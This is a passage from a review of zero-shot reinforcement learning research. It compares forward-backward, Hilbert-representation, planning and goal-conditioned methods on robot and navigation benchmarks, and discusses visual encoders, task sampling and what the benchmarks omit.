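Across logs from four exploration algorithms, VC-FB scored below FB in 10 of 12 full-log comparisons and above it in 9 of 12 small-log ones, though many of the gaps are within the noise. Penalising unfamiliar actions therefore seems to lower scores slightly when data are plentiful and raise them when data are scarce. BREEZE had the best score in 9 of the 12 full-log comparisons, and Hilbert representations (HILP) had the best in the other three. HILP also beat FB in 11 of the 12, while Laplacian features, which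 came second in the earlier benchmark, scored below FB in 10.

These scores are optimistic because they come from the point in training at which the agents did best on the test tasks, and an engineer who doesn't know the reward couldn't choose that point. The small logs are also random samples of varied logs, so they test the effect of having less data more than the effect of having less varied data.

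Diverse data can be hard to collect on a real robot. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that when an FB agent collected its own data on a simulated four-legged robot by choosing tasks at random, the data narrowed to a few kinds of behaviour and zero-shot performance was worse.

### Planning compared with learned policies

A forward model needs only single transitions for training, so poor data might harm it less than methods that learn long-range values. Sobal and colleagues tested this on 23 reward-free datasets from two navigation environments. They trained their planner's encoder on latent prediction and inverse dynamics, plus a term to prevent collapse, and compared the planner with HILP and four goal-conditioned methods.

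In the main environment, the agent sees a 64 × 64 image of two rooms joined by a door and has 200 steps to reach a point in the other room. The table shows success rates after training on 3 million transitions. The second column gives results when every logged trajectory stays inside one room.

| Method | Purposeful movement | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
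| Goal-conditioned IQL | 94% | 22% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 89% | 15% |
| Goal-conditioned imitation | 86% | 8% |
| Planning | 80% | 34% |

With good data, planning performed worst. The goal-conditioned methods learned policies from purposeful trajectories, while the planner used them only to learn how the agent moves. When the data contained no trips through the door, the goal-conditioned methods performed very poorly and the planner's success rate fell by more than half, but HILP still succeeded every time. The data probably doesn't contain enough information to determine the travel time between the rooms, so HILP's success may depend heavily on how its network extrapolates between similar images.

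Shorter and noisier trajectories had a similar effect. The longest trips take about 90 steps, and the goal-conditioned methods failed when each logged episode lasted only 16. They also did poorly when the logged agent moved at random, because it rarely went far, so distant goals never appeared in training. Drawing training goals from other trajectories didn't help, although Q-learning-style updates can combine trajectories in principle. HILP and the planner did much better in both cases. With only a few thousand transitions, the planner still reached almost half of its goals, whereas HILP needed more data than the other methods.

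Sobal and colleagues tested a new kind of task in which the agent had to escape a pursuer that always took the shortest path towards it. Goal-conditioned methods can only approach a state, so the test compared the planner, which maximised its distance from the pursuer, with HILP, which moved in the direction opposite to the pursuer in code space. The planner escaped more often and kept further away, possibly because it looks several steps ahead, while moving directly away can end in a corner.

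Only the planner generalised to mazes with new walls, and it did so after training on as few as five layouts. However, new walls change the transitions, not the reward. Evaluation was about 100 times slower with planning than with the learned policies. All of these experiments used simple navigation, so it is unclear whether a robot with many joints would benefit in the same way.

### Learning from images

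The two-room tests used simple images with nothing irrelevant in them. On simulated robots, FB and HILP score far lower from camera images than from state variables. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, traced this gap to the encoder. They trained HILP on Walker from state variables, from images, and from images with their own encoder, then checked whether each version's predictions ranked trajectories by their true return.

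All three versions predicted rewards that followed the true returns closely. The predicted values also did so in the first and third versions, but much less in the ordinary image version. The features that describe tasks still worked with images, and the problem was in the successor features computed on top of the encoder. In the ordinary image version, the successor loss also trains the encoder, which Sun and colleagues found often attended to parts of the image unrelated to the robot's movement.

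The encoder is trained separately, on forward and inverse dynamics losses. It also has to make the same predictions from a masked image that keeps only the pixels with the most influence on the predicted value. The full system, which also has a more flexible policy network, outperformed earlier methods on 16 tasks with logs from four exploration algorithms. The three-way comparison is better evidence about the encoder because the full system changed the policy network too.

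This system combines both families. Action-focused losses train the encoder that feeds the policy, and HILP's travel-time features describe the tasks.

### Which rewards the policies practise on

A zero-shot agent trains on artificial rewards before it sees a real one, usually by drawing a random task vector z and training the policy on the reward φ(s)ᵀz. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that most random vectors are poor training tasks. A robot's body restricts it to a small range of behaviours, so policies differ along only a few directions in feature space, and a random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

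They prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over random unit vectors z, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d,

where the λs are the variances of the policies' discounted feature sums along their main directions. If policies differ along three directions with a variance of 1 each, the average is 0.06 with 50 features and 0.003 with 1,000. Noise in training can then hide the difference between a good policy and a bad one.

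One method builds training task vectors from logged trajectories instead of sampling them at random. It takes random stretches of the trajectories, adds up the discounted features along each one, and scales the sum to length 1. This gives the task vector that maximises the return of that stretch. A simple probability model fitted to these vectors then supplies the training tasks. Across seven ways of learning features, this raised zero-shot scores on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped by 20% on average. Random sampling got worse quickly beyond 100 features and nearly failed at 750 on Cheetah and Walker, while scores fell much less with the new method. Mixing in random vectors usually lowered scores.

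The proof assumes that the length of the feature vectors stays bounded as d grows. Many systems instead scale them to length √d, so the sum of the λs can grow with d. That may be why FB still scored 764 on Walker with 512 features in Jajoo and colleagues' own implementation. So the collapse may depend on the implementation, but the gain at 50 features is more relevant to earlier comparisons. The new sampling also narrowed the gaps between feature types, and some of the largest gains were for autoencoder features, which had done badly in the eleven-method benchmark. Some of the differences in such benchmarks may therefore come from the choice of practice tasks. The experiments didn't include a maze, where no choice of practice tasks would let x and y represent a goal.

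The choice of z also matters once the real reward arrives. FB averages the reward times B over the log, so states that are common in the log dominate the result. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, keep the trained FB model and search for a better z. The model already predicts where each policy goes, so it can estimate how much more often the policy for z visits a logged state and action than the log does:

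w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) E[ F(s₀, a₀, z) ]ᵀ B(s, a),

averaged over starting states s₀ and first actions a₀. Weighting the logged rewards by w estimates the policy's return without running it, and the search adjusts z to increase this estimate while staying close to the original z. On 16 control tasks, the average rose from FB's 593 to 627. On eight OGBench datasets, it rose only from 45% to 47% of goals, although success on a puzzle task went from 0% to 14%. The search needs no practice on the task, but it is an optimisation, so it goes beyond the elementary computation that Touati and colleagues allow.

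The ranking of methods can depend on which tasks are included. On the same 16 tasks, FB averages 593, TD-JEPA 553 and HILP 539. Without the four point-mass tasks, TD-JEPA averages 619, FB 570 and HILP 551.

### Whether the encoder needs a policy

Jajoo and colleagues conclude that features from action-conditioned dynamics, learned without reference to any policy, are enough for competitive zero-shot performance, whereas Bagatella and colleagues conclude that predicting many steps ahead under the learned policies matters. RLDP, the policy-independent method, did best on the narrow D4RL logs, where guesses about missing actions do the most harm and each dataset has only one test reward. TD-JEPA's clearest advantage was on camera images with broad exploratory logs, where there is less guessing and the encoder has more irrelevant detail to discard. RLDP also fell well behind on OGBench from state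 variables, where the agent must reach distant goals and predictions of a few steps contain little about travel time. But HILP did as well as TD-JEPA there without predicting the learned policies' futures, which suggests that long-range information mattered more than the policy. Implementation could also explain part of the disagreement, since RLDP was slightly ahead of FB on robot control in Jajoo and colleagues' tests and behind it in Bagatella and colleagues'. The most direct test would be to run TD-JEPA on the narrow D4RL logs, which neither group did.

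### What the tests leave out

Almost none of the test rewards depend on something the agent can't control. The robot tasks reward speed and posture, the mazes reward position, and the manipulation tasks reward moving objects that the robot can push. An encoder that discards everything outside the agent's control loses nothing on such tasks, and does better when the images contain distractions. The pursuit test came closest to an exception, but the agent received the pursuer's position through the input normally used for the goal, so its encoder never had to extract it from the scene. The catcher games remain a better test because the frozen representation had to include the falling fruit, but they are small and have one reward each.

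Most of the environments are also deterministic, which favours methods that learn from states without actions, because giving credit to lucky outcomes does no harm when outcomes don't depend on chance. Touati and colleagues warn that their conclusions might differ in random environments, and both Sobal and colleagues and Asadulaev and colleagues leave such environments out. OGBench's teleport mazes are random, and results there are mixed.

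Jeen also tested FB when the agent's observations are noisy or sometimes missing. Noise in the input to B makes FB misidentify the task, while noise in the input to F and the policy makes it misidentify the state. To address this, Jeen gave these networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

The choice of rewards has changed little since the first benchmark. Bendib and colleagues tested on the same 12 robot tasks as Touati and colleagues, and Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues reused eight of them. The agents never train on these rewards, but for several years researchers have tuned their methods knowing the tests would use them. Four rewards per robot also give little evidence of whether a method's guarantee holds, because the guarantee covers a whole family of rewards.

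None of these comparisons includes reward-based bisimulation. The agents train without rewards, which would make a bisimulation encoder collapse. A fair comparison would train the encoder on one reward and test it on another. The Deep Bisimulation for Control paper includes one such test, in which the encoder was trained on Walker's walking reward and then frozen while new policies learned to stand and to run. Lehnert and colleagues also changed the reward, but only on grids and small random processes. An engineer could extend the Walker test to the zero-shot benchmarks by adding one task's reward to an existing log, training and freezing the encoder, and comparing it with reward-free encoders on the other tasks.
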